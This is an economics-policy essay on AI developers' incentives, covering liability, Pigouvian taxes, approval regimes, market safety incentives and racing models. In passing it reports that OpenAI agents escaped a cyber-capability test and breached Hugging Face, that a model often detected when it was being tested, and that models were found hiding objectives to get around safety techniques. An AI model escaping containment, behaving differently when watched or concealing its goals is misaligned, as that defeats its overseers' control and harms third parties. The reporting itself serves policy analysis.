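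The developer suffers as much from harm to society as any one household does, but ignores the harm to the *N* other households. Let *v* be the value of the system to one user, and *h* the expected harm to each household from that person's use. The developer profits from releasing the system if *v* is greater than *h*. Society benefits only if *v* is greater than (*N* + 1) × *h*. If there are 999 other households and *v* is $100, the developer will accept an *h* of up to $100, but society should accept no more than 10 cents.

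When a system's effects are moderately uncertain, the developer releases it even though society would want it tested first. When the effects are very uncertain, even the developer prefers to test first, and when there is little uncertainty, immediate release is best for society too. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that banning only the riskiest systems would not correct developers' incentives.

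A Pigouvian tax charges a company for the harm it imposes on others. Guerreiro and colleagues consider two versions. An ex-post tax charges the developer for harm after it occurs, much like strict liability, except that the government collects the money. An ex-ante tax charges the developer at release for the harm the system is expected to cause. If everyone agrees on the risks and the developer can always pay, either tax leads it to make the best choices for society.

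Ex-ante and ex-post taxes differ when the developer can lose only a limited amount. Suppose a system would earn $2 billion, equal to its full value to users, but has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the developer should not release it. If an ex-post tax can take no more than the $2 billion in revenue, a 1% chance of losing that amount makes the expected tax only $20 million, so the developer releases the system. An ex-ante tax of $5 billion would take all the revenue upfront and leave no reason to release it.

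Disagreement about the risk also weakens the ex-post tax. If the developer thinks the chance of disaster is 0.01%, it expects to pay $50 million, even if it could cover all the damage. The ex-ante tax is still $5 billion, because the government uses its own estimate. But Guerreiro and colleagues reject the ex-ante tax as impractical. A developer might have to pay billions for harm that never happens. It might also build something too risky because it expects good test results and therefore a low tax. Correcting for its optimism would require the government to know what the developer believes, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

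That last problem seems to matter little for the release decision. In the model's equations, the government charges the developer for the expected harm to all *N* households, so the developer's optimism affects only its own share, one part in *N* + 1. A stronger objection is that it would be hard to charge billions based on a disputed probability.

### What testing adds

Testing gives the developer a chance to withdraw a dangerous system. In the $2 billion example, releasing the system without a test would cost society $3 billion on average. If a cheap and harmless test could reveal whether the disaster would happen, the developer would cancel the release if it would, and society would have a 99% chance of gaining $2 billion. The project would then be worth $1.98 billion on average.

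Testing can therefore make a more ambitious system worth attempting. In a numerical example by Guerreiro and colleagues, which measures innovation on an arbitrary scale, the best level for society is 0.16 without testing and 10.7 with it. An unregulated developer would choose 0.6 and release the system to everyone immediately.

These results depend on the generous assumptions that a test on a tiny group does almost no harm and that withdrawing a system ends its effects. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test. Rodriguez also reports that an OpenAI model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence that it was safe.

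Because developers can lose only limited sums, Guerreiro and colleagues recommend mandatory testing and regulatory approval, as with new medicines. Under this policy, which does not include liability, the regulator requires a test when the expected harm from immediate release exceeds the benefits, and approves release if the results show that the benefits exceed the harm.

Developers would still build systems that are somewhat too risky, because they would ignore the harm that approved systems cause others. In theory, the regulator could prevent this by threatening to reject every system without the ideal level of innovation. But the threat would not be credible, because once a developer had built a different system that was still beneficial, the regulator would have good reason to approve it. Adding liability should help, even if it covers only part of the loss, because the developer would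 have to consider some of the remaining harm. That supports Amodei's combination of regulation and liability, although Guerreiro and colleagues do not model it.

The model has only one developer, so its case for regulation does not depend on a race between developers. If the same approval rule applied to several rivals, it would also stop them from gaining an advantage by skipping tests.

### What regulators do not know

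Like Weil, Amodei recognises that regulators often lack the information they need. He associates this objection with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central authorities cannot know enough to manage an economy. Anthropic has had a similar problem with its own voluntary safety policy. Amodei says a fixed list of requirements can easily lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that hardly matter, while the list leaves out some of the biggest risks. A law is much harder to revise than a company's policy.

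He answers partly that regulators should learn before they set strict rules, so he first supported transparency laws. He thinks the main dangers are now clear enough for binding rules. He would allow models to be blocked only for specific risks and would rely on technical experts for the assessments. Evaluators who work inside a company could also see how it trains its models, instead of only testing the finished product.

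The blogger thezvi supports these measures but doubts they will be strict enough. A company could write a risk report that satisfies the law without revealing much. Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's transparency law and another for its own use. Developers have also given evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Guerreiro and colleagues think governments need to spend heavily on computing power and expertise to catch up. They cite a count in which industry had developed 71 large AI models and governments two.

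A regulator can make a better decision than the developer even if it knows less about the risk. In the example with 999 households, the developer accepts 1,000 times as much harm as it should, even though it knows the risk exactly. A regulator that underestimated the harm tenfold would accept only ten times as much as it should. If it overestimated the harm tenfold, it would reject some systems that would benefit society. The regulator's advantage would be smaller if the developer bore much more than one thousandth of the harm.

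## The case for relying on markets and voluntary commitments

David Sacks thinks the leading developers already have enough to lose. He was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. When Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down without new rules or an antitrust exemption. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, which contains much of the case for leaving safety to markets and the companies' own promises.

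### What a careless developer stands to lose

One argument for relying on markets is that alignment is largely a product feature that customers will pay for, because a business that gives an AI agent access to its files and accounts needs the agent to follow instructions. Sacks says the market already punishes models that behave in unpredictable or unauthorised ways. He thinks that after the Hugging Face break-in, it is good business for OpenAI and Anthropic to give up some raw power for reliability.

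The owners also have a lot at stake. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). If a disaster would wipe out the company, cutting the disaster's probability by one percentage point is worth $9.65 billion to shareholders, more than 480 times the cost of the $20 million safety measure in the earlier example. In some formal models of AI competition, developers show restraint because a disaster would harm them too. But limited liability caps shareholders' losses, so a $10 trillion catastrophe would cost them no more than a $1 trillion one.

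Sacks relies on courts as well as customers. He says developers face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reads this as a preference for liability over an approval process. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal for a federal AI law, similarly argues that new liability laws are unnecessary for at least the next few years, because judge-made law already lets people sue over harm from AI, whereas a federal statute shields many internet services. Weil also wants developers to fear lawsuits, but thinks they would pay too little under existing law.

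Developers have taken some precautions before any law required them. In its endorsement of SB 53, California's transparency law, Anthropic pointed out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar safety frameworks while competing vigorously. Kahn reports that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, tightened its test environments and expanded its monitoring, partly because an unreleased model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own framework. Several companies also made joint promises in the White House commitments of September.

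The usual objection is that a developer that slows down alone will fall behind. Sacks answers that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow down together without anyone else. How long they could do so depends on their lead. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) puts Meta's open models, which anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed ones. The two companies would therefore lose little by pausing for a few weeks, but Meta could overtake them during the longer slowdown that Amodei wants. Sacks also tells them to agree not to build superintelligence while warning them not to form a cartel, but such an agreement might count as a cartel under antitrust law.

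### When safety helps a company win customers

Nikita Tsoy of Sofia University states the market argument mathematically in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. Tsoy considers a provider that rents a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

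The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee for using the model. Each agency then decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and finally the agencies compete by choosing how much to sell. The agencies bear all the accident costs, such as lost reputation and fines, so the provider cares about accidents only because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

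With the exponents renamed for readability, an agency's cost for each unit it sells is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*ʳ)ˢ

Here *n* is the amount of safety data the provider uses and *k* is the amount the agency adds. The exponent *r* is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits a travel agency less well than the agency's own. A higher *s* means accidents fall faster as training increases. *b* represents the accident costs that more training can reduce, and *a* covers all other costs, including accidents that no amount of training would prevent.

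An agency that has fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from its rivals. Each agency considers the customers it gains but not the loss to its rivals, so it trains its chatbot more than it would if all the agencies were maximising their joint profit. In the earlier example of two developers, competition had the opposite effect because a developer won customers by skipping the safety measure.

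The size of the effect depends on the number of agencies, *m*, and on how similar their products are, which Tsoy measures with a number *γ* between 0 and 1. An agency's gain from lowering its own costs exceeds the industry's gain by a factor of

(2 + *γ* × (*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*)

With five agencies and a *γ* of 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If *s* is 1 and the agencies do some of the training themselves, each chatbot ends up with about 53% more effective safety data than would maximise joint profit.

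Joint profit is a low standard because it leaves out the travellers. Tsoy also calculates the best level when their gains from better and cheaper services are included, but not the harm they suffer in accidents. By that standard, the same five agencies do slightly too little, and only eight or more would do too much. Adding competitors doesn't make the chatbots safer either. Going from two agencies to five reduces each chatbot's safety data by about 17%, because each agency sells less and gains less from lowering its cost per sale.

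The provider's training improves every agency's chatbot at once, but the provider pays for it before bargaining over fees, and the fees give it only part of the value created. Suppose agencies pay a flat subscription, the provider has half the bargaining power and *r* is 0.5. The provider then does about a quarter of the training that would maximise joint profit. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more training, but each bargains separately.

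As long as the agencies do some training of their own, they make up the provider's shortfall, so the chatbots are just as safe, but the work costs more than it should. If the provider does so much that the agencies add nothing, it alone determines how safe the chatbots are. It may then invest too little or too much, because competition also makes each agency willing to pay more for safety than the industry gains from it.

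In an appendix, Tsoy makes the provider liable too. New liability makes each prevented accident worth more, but it also raises costs and shrinks the market, which leaves less to gain from safety. Whether companies invest more in safety depends on two quantities multiplied together: the accident costs that training can reduce, and the gap between the most a customer would pay and the unavoidable cost of serving them. If liability doubles the first and shrinks the second by 10%, the product rises by 80% and companies invest more. If it raises the first by only 5% and still shrinks the second by 10%, the product falls by 5.5% and they invest slightly less. New liability therefore works best for accidents that training can prevent.

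If the law instead moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and safety and profits stay the same. Safety would then depend little on who in the supply chain pays the victim, as long as everyone can pay and the companies can adjust their prices.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that become rarer at a predictable rate as training data grows. In the model, developers also don't race to release first. In another appendix, adding other providers lowers the fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. The results therefore support relying on markets to limit bad advice or offensive answers, where the seller suffers when its product fails, but they don't support relying on markets to prevent thefts from strangers or a pandemic.

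### Benefits that developers do not keep

A developer's accounts leave out benefits to other people as well as harms. AIER, an American free-market institute, cites a 2004 paper in which the economist William Nordhaus estimated that producers outside farming kept about 2.2% of the total benefits of technological advances in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Almost all the rest went to consumers.

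Suppose a new AI model would bring $100 billion in benefits and an expected $5 billion of harm to outsiders. Releasing it would leave society an expected $95 billion better off. But a developer that keeps 2.2% of the benefits earns only $2.2 billion, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it would expect to lose $2.8 billion and would cancel the release.

A developer that bears only part of the harm could still be too cautious if it keeps an even smaller share of the benefits. In the earlier example, the developer bore $500 million of a $10.5 billion accident, or nearly 5%. If it also kept 2.2% of the benefits, it would release a model only when the benefits were more than twice the harm, while society would want the release whenever the benefits exceeded the harm. This may be the best argument against charging developers more, since it accepts that they ignore most of the harm they cause.

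The reply is that benefits a developer can't capture may justify a subsidy, but they don't justify exempting it from liability for harm. Suppose a $100 million safety measure would halve the expected harm in the example, saving outsiders $2.5 billion. A developer with no liability would release the model and skip the measure. If it were liable but received a $3 billion subsidy for the release, it would expect to make $200 million without the measure and $2.6 billion with it, so it would buy the measure and release the model.

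A subsidy of this kind requires the government to estimate the benefits of a release. It also doesn't resolve Ramakrishnan's objection, because a liable developer could still make its model refuse too many questions. Nordhaus's average may not fit AI either. Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025, according to *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, so it has passed on a great deal of value while earning nothing overall. Investors value the company at $965 billion, so they presumably don't expect that to continue.

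### Useful products that liability might deter

People who worry about broad liability often have these uncaptured benefits in mind. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and a developer that must pay for harm from all of them may withdraw the ones that earn it little. *Be It Enacted* supports relying on existing law for now but says a healthy AI industry may eventually require profound changes to liability.

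The argument is weaker when users receive the benefits themselves. Suppose a year of answers to medical questions is worth $50 to a typical user, causes $2 of expected harm per user and sells for $1. A liable developer would lose money at that price, but it could charge $3 and most users would still pay. The higher price would drive away only people who value the answers at less than $3, and for some of them the expected harm is greater than that value.

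Raising the price doesn't help when the benefits go to people who pay nothing. A model might help one laboratory make a discovery that every other laboratory then uses, or find and fix a security flaw that would have exposed millions of people. If the same model also causes an accident, the victims can sue the developer, but the people it protected won't pay for that protection. A system that prevents ten deaths for each one it causes could still be unprofitable under strict liability.

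Courts can also make mistakes. If juries often blame a model for harm it did not cause, or award damages several times larger than the harm, developers will withdraw worthwhile products, even when users pay what those products are worth to them. A negligence rule reduces this danger but leaves more of the harm with victims.

### Whether safety rules protect large companies

Regulatory capture occurs when companies gain control over the officials who regulate them. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, an American airline regulator that never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. In October 2025, when he still worked at the White House, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

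Rules can favour large companies even if officials are honest, because many compliance costs do not grow with the size of the company. Suppose an audit costs $10 million a year. Kahn reported that Anthropic's annual revenue was on course for $65 billion in August, so the audit would cost it about 0.015% of revenue. A startup with $20 million in revenue would spend half of it. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* contrasts this with liability, which grows with what a product does and would therefore cost Anthropic more than the startup.

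Anthropic's June 2026 proposals include risk reports at least every six months and a duty to hire an independent evaluator, according to The Decoder. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, objects that a ten-person startup could not cope with complex compliance rules. It compares Anthropic to a brand-name drug maker that designs an approval process for generics so costly that none reach the market. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* adds that companies protected from competition have less reason to improve their products to keep customers.

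Amodei replies that the laws Anthropic supports exempt smaller companies. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), he writes that California's SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption. He adds that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them work with the company, many as customers. In August 2026 he said the company tries to write proposals that slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage.

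The federal framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. They would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The $10 million audit would therefore cost any covered developer less than 2% of its annual AI revenue or less than 1% of its annual AI research and development spending.

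The history of state laws is also evidence against the idea that AI regulation is a plot against startups. California lawmakers raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped independent audits to satisfy opponents, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires audits but applies only to the largest developers. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill. A group linked to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it.

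Sacks returned to the exemptions in October, when Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill. He warned that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing power gets cheaper. Under the June framework, though, a startup that crossed it would stay exempt until it also met the revenue or spending condition. Anthropic has said it may make sense to add a threshold based on what models can do, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. Startups would then rely even more on the financial conditions to stay exempt.

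These exemptions answer most of the complaint about startups, but they do not help Meta, which *Against AI Regulatory Capture* considers the most exposed competitor. Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year and can afford any audit, but nobody can recall its open models once people have downloaded them. A regulator therefore has to be stricter before the release of an open model than before the release of a closed one, which it can reverse. That would put Meta at a disadvantage, and whether that is fair depends on how much danger open models add.

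Sacks also predicts that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", like the offices where Americans wait for driving licences, and that models would queue for approval while Chinese developers carried on. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Large chains probably find the rules easier to follow, but he thinks the public is still better off with them. The restaurant comparison works for a test with a clear pass mark that any developer can meet, but the airline board would be a closer precedent if officials had wide discretion over who may build AI.

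A company can also weaken rules by shaping them. Anthropic's draft AI bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Only a federal judge in Washington could order the suspension, at the Commerce Department's request. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

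In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi, who wants much stricter rules than Sacks does, called the draft bill's terms unacceptable. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft was meant for discussion and did not include everything the company wants. He also said it would preserve the states' judge-made liability law, which Sacks relies on to keep developers careful.

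## How much of the harm developers bear themselves

Sacks claims that developers already have enough to lose. This is more convincing when an accident harms a large customer, which can cancel its contract, than when it harms a stranger, who may never learn which company's model caused the damage.

| Who suffers the harm | What returns to the developer | What mostly does not |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Lost sales, refunds, damages | Losses of small customers who cannot tell what went wrong |
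| Third parties at home | Damages if they can trace the harm and sue, bad publicity | Small, delayed or untraceable losses |
| People in other countries | Lost sales there, fines from regulators that can reach the company | Harm in places where the developer sells little and owns nothing |
| Everyone at once | The losses of its own staff and owners, including their lives | The losses of everyone else |

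The table leaves out falls in the developer's share price, which mostly reflect what investors expect the company to lose from lower sales, damages and new regulation. Including them would count those losses twice.

### Large customers and scattered victims

Anthropic's revenue was more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and five customers supplied a quarter of it, according to NDTV's *IPO-Bound Anthropic Warns Of 'Existential Risks To Humanity'*. At that rate, those customers pay an average of about $2.2 billion a year each. Losing one of them over an unsafe model would hurt Anthropic financially, even though it would save the cost of serving that customer.

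A large harm may cost the developer almost nothing if it is spread thinly across many people. If a model costs 100 million people $100 each, the total is $10 billion, but few of them would sue over $100. Bengio and colleagues identify a market failure when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace and fall on third parties. Some harms are so diffuse that nobody could divide up the blame. For example, people may trust online sources less as AI spreads, and Askell and colleagues think it may be difficult to hold any one company liable for that.

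Delay makes a payment for harm count for less in a developer's decisions, even when the developer is sure to owe it. A company that discounts future costs at 10% a year treats a $100 million payment due in 20 years as about $15 million today. A government using a 3% rate would count the same payment as about $55 million. The managers who took the risk may also have left by the time the payment is due.

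Harm is especially hard to trace to a developer when AI agents act for people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an agent that places a harmful order with a vendor. The order had several causes. The vendor's web page was misleading, a search tool passed it to the model, the model followed it, someone had given the agent authority to buy, and the review process let the agent repeat the order. The order can hurt a rival vendor, or workers if the goods matter for safety, and none of them agreed to let the agent act. If, for example, a victim has a 50% chance of finding out that AI was involved, then a 50% chance of identifying the developer, and then a 40% chance of winning in court, the developer can expect to pay for only 10% of the harm.

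Customers won't always press a developer to protect outsiders. Askell and colleagues mention software that estimates how risky it is to release an accused person before trial. If the software is biased, the accused suffer, but the authorities that buy it may be satisfied.

Developers face even less pressure from abroad. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A developer has few sales to lose in those regions if its model helps criminals defraud people who have never used it. Governments also differ in their ability to regulate AI, and companies can move to avoid strict rules.

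Bad publicity can hurt a developer even if no victim sues. But an accident may make people distrust the whole industry, as Anthropic warned its investors. Rivals then bear part of the loss, and customers who distrust every developer equally have no reason to switch to a safer one. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also warned that other companies might not adopt similar safety measures. Anthropic's own care therefore gives it only limited protection from losses caused by distrust of the industry.

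### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in shows how harm is divided between a developer and others. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their cyberattack abilities and downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). OpenAI (2026) found that they had also used four accounts on other companies' services. None of this affected OpenAI's own customer data, products or services, so no customer had to leave over a failed product.

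Hugging Face did much of the emergency work itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it rebuilt the affected servers, replaced passwords and access keys, brought in outside investigators and had staff working around the clock. It found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models it hosts, but it advised users to replace their access keys as a precaution. Other companies' safeguards added to the work. When Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, the safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open model on its own computers.

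At first, Hugging Face didn't know whom to hold responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said publicly that its models were behind it. According to Avcioglu, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. If OpenAI had missed the connection or kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have known whom to seek compensation from. In December, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, was still calling for mandatory disclosure of cyberattacks by AI agents, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026).

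Delangue asked OpenAI for a full record of the agents' actions and for $100 million worth of computing power. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. The computing power was for building cyber defences, so the $100 million is not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses. Delangue did not want to sue, explaining that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for a long court fight with the largest developers (*Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой*, 2026). A victim might therefore not seek damages even when the harm is large, recent and traced to a company that admits it.

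OpenAI did suffer losses. It shut down the unreleased research model involved, hired outside experts and introduced strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". It also helped Hugging Face investigate and gave it access to models to improve its defences. A two-week training pause in August added to OpenAI's losses. In November California sued the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Lost research time was probably among the largest of these losses.

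Sacks can fairly point out that OpenAI made most of these changes before any court or regulator forced it to. Costs like these can make a developer more careful even if none of the money reaches the victim. But the prospect of them did not make OpenAI careful enough beforehand. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company's models had already reached the open internet by 26 May and that an internal team had noticed. OpenAI later acknowledged that early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

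Stopping the tests in May would have delayed OpenAI's work and mainly protected other companies, and developers have too little reason to take such measures. But OpenAI may have failed to see how serious the signals were. In that case, expecting to pay more for any harm would have helped only by giving the company a reason to examine the signals more closely.

### Whether the fear of extinction is enough

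Limited liability protects founders' personal assets, but they would still die if their model killed everyone. In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace argues that even people who know of this danger may not have enough reason to hold a model back, because their own share of the harm can be small compared with the benefit they receive, and because holding back achieves little if others go ahead.

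One of her examples is a person choosing between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human lawyer for $10,000. The person believes that AI systems like this one are gradually taking power away from humanity, and cares about that. But one purchase adds very little to the problem, so they don't spend the extra $9,900 on the human lawyer.

In another example, someone has to decide whether to deploy the largest model so far. They think there is a 1% chance that it threatens humanity. They care a lot about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as they care about their career. Calling off the project would badly damage that career.

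Let *p* be the chance that the model causes extinction, *V* the value the person puts on humanity's survival and *c* what they lose by calling off the project, with *V* and *c* both measured in careers. The person calls it off only if

*p* × *V* > *c*

With a *p* of 1% and a *V* of 10, the left side is 0.1, so the person deploys the model if they would lose more than a tenth of their career by calling it off. If calling it off would end their career, they would have to value humanity's survival at more than 100 careers to do so.

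The same comparison works with money and the person's own life. Suppose a founder would make $20 million by releasing a model three months sooner and considers their own death as bad as losing $1 billion. Fear of death alone would stop the founder only if the chance of extinction were above 2%. With about eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so even a model that prevented every death for those three months would save only about 15 million lives.

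A more altruistic founder might regard extinction as ten times worse than their own death, or as bad as losing $10 billion. That founder would still accept an extinction risk of up to 0.2%, which means 16 million expected deaths. Eight billion lives are at stake, so a founder who counts only their own life, or even ten lives, considers a tiny part of the total loss.

This arithmetic is least reliable for high risks, because many people would refuse a 10% chance of dying at any price. Fear of death probably rules out the most reckless decisions, but it does less to prevent disasters that most people would survive. If a model had a 1% chance of causing a pandemic that killed one person in 100, the founder's own chance of dying would be about 1 in 10,000. That risk would count as a $100,000 loss to the founder, while the expected death toll worldwide would be 800,000.

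Competition weakens this restraint. If the first founder believes there is a 90% chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous model anyway, holding back removes only a tenth of the danger, and the founder would go ahead with a risk of up to 20%. Bengio and colleagues report that some companies already describe their risk tolerance in terms of how much a model adds to the danger from existing models and other technologies. If every developer uses that standard, the total danger can keep growing even though each model adds only a little.

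Grace also expected that in many scenarios extinction risks from AI would take at least decades to play out, so people would give them little weight against immediate benefits. That part of the argument has weakened since 2022. The internet takeover that Amodei fears could come soon enough to threaten the decision-makers as well as future generations.

Her argument shows that a reasonable person could take such a risk, but not that developers are taking it for private gain. According to Mint, Anthropic presents even its sale of shares as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI. If its founders are right that a careful company at the frontier makes extinction less likely, fear of death gives them a reason to keep building. But they also profit from that belief, and outsiders can't easily check it.

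Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that one of Anthropic's researchers put it above 10%. Both estimates cover AI as a whole, not a single model. Both also come from people at one developer, and the risk they expect may be very different from the risk the public would accept. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established way to validate developers' decisions to accept a risk before they release a model.

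### What founders, staff and investors stand to gain

The $20 million in the example is small for a founder of a leading developer. The investment site InterCapital puts the stake of each of Anthropic's seven founders at about $8 billion, based on the company's valuation in May. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). That would leave each with about $1.6 billion, which would grow by $20 million if the share price rose 1.25%.

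The pledge reduces what the founders can personally gain by taking risks. It doesn't remove the incentive entirely, because a founder who cares about the causes that receive the money still wants the shares to be worth more. The founders can also give the shares away without losing their voting majority.

Staff who own shares also gain from growth, although some have acted on their fears anyway. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor. When this happens, the company loses a skilled employee, and it can lose more if the warning frightens customers or persuades colleagues to leave.

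Early investors can make large gains and sell before any delayed harm appears. The venture capital firm Accel's stake in Anthropic more than quadrupled in value within months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. An investor in that position can eventually sell once the shares trade publicly. Buyers will pay less if they expect lawsuits or lost sales, which reduces the seller's gain, but they have no financial reason to pay less because of harm that will never cost the company anything.

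The section of Anthropic's offering documents that warns buyers about risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). It says that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that the company may become less able to measure whether the models behave as intended. It also says that Anthropic may not be able to insure itself adequately, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

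These warnings show that Anthropic knows about the dangers, but their length is a poor guide to how much of the harm it would bear. Risk factors are meant to tell investors what could hurt their investment, so they include a catastrophe because it would damage Anthropic's business. The damage to everyone else could be thousands of times larger.

The documents also show a reason to hurry that would remain even if the founders gave away every share. Anthropic has committed more than $800 billion to computing power, with some agreements lasting until 2045, according to NDTV. Its agreements with SpaceX's AI business will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At that rate, if Anthropic delayed a new model by three months, it would still owe about $9.3 billion for those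 months. It could use the computers to serve existing customers or do safety research in the meantime. But most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, and it warned investors that slower-than-expected growth could strain its finances and make a default more likely.

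## What formal models say about competition and safety

Anthropic would have computing bills to pay even without rivals, so competition is only part of the pressure on it to hurry. Researchers have built mathematical models to work out how much competition adds. In most of these models, a disaster ruins every developer, so each has some reason to be careful. Whether that reason outweighs the reward for finishing first depends largely on how great the danger is and whether developers can see and respond to what their rivals do.

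### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works; otherwise, the system causes a disaster. A winner that chose 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

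Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is a slightly greater chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in *n* if there are *n* teams. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

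*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1 / *n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its system riskier, while the gain from extra speed stays the same. The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
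| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing who is ahead and by how much makes the race more dangerous because teams can react to a close contest. Suppose the best team leads the runner-up by 0.1 and *e* is 1. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.1, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake. The leader therefore chooses 0.1 and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

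These results have exceptions. When enmity is low and taking risks matters more than skill, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats many others.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk of disaster. Halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20% for five teams that know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

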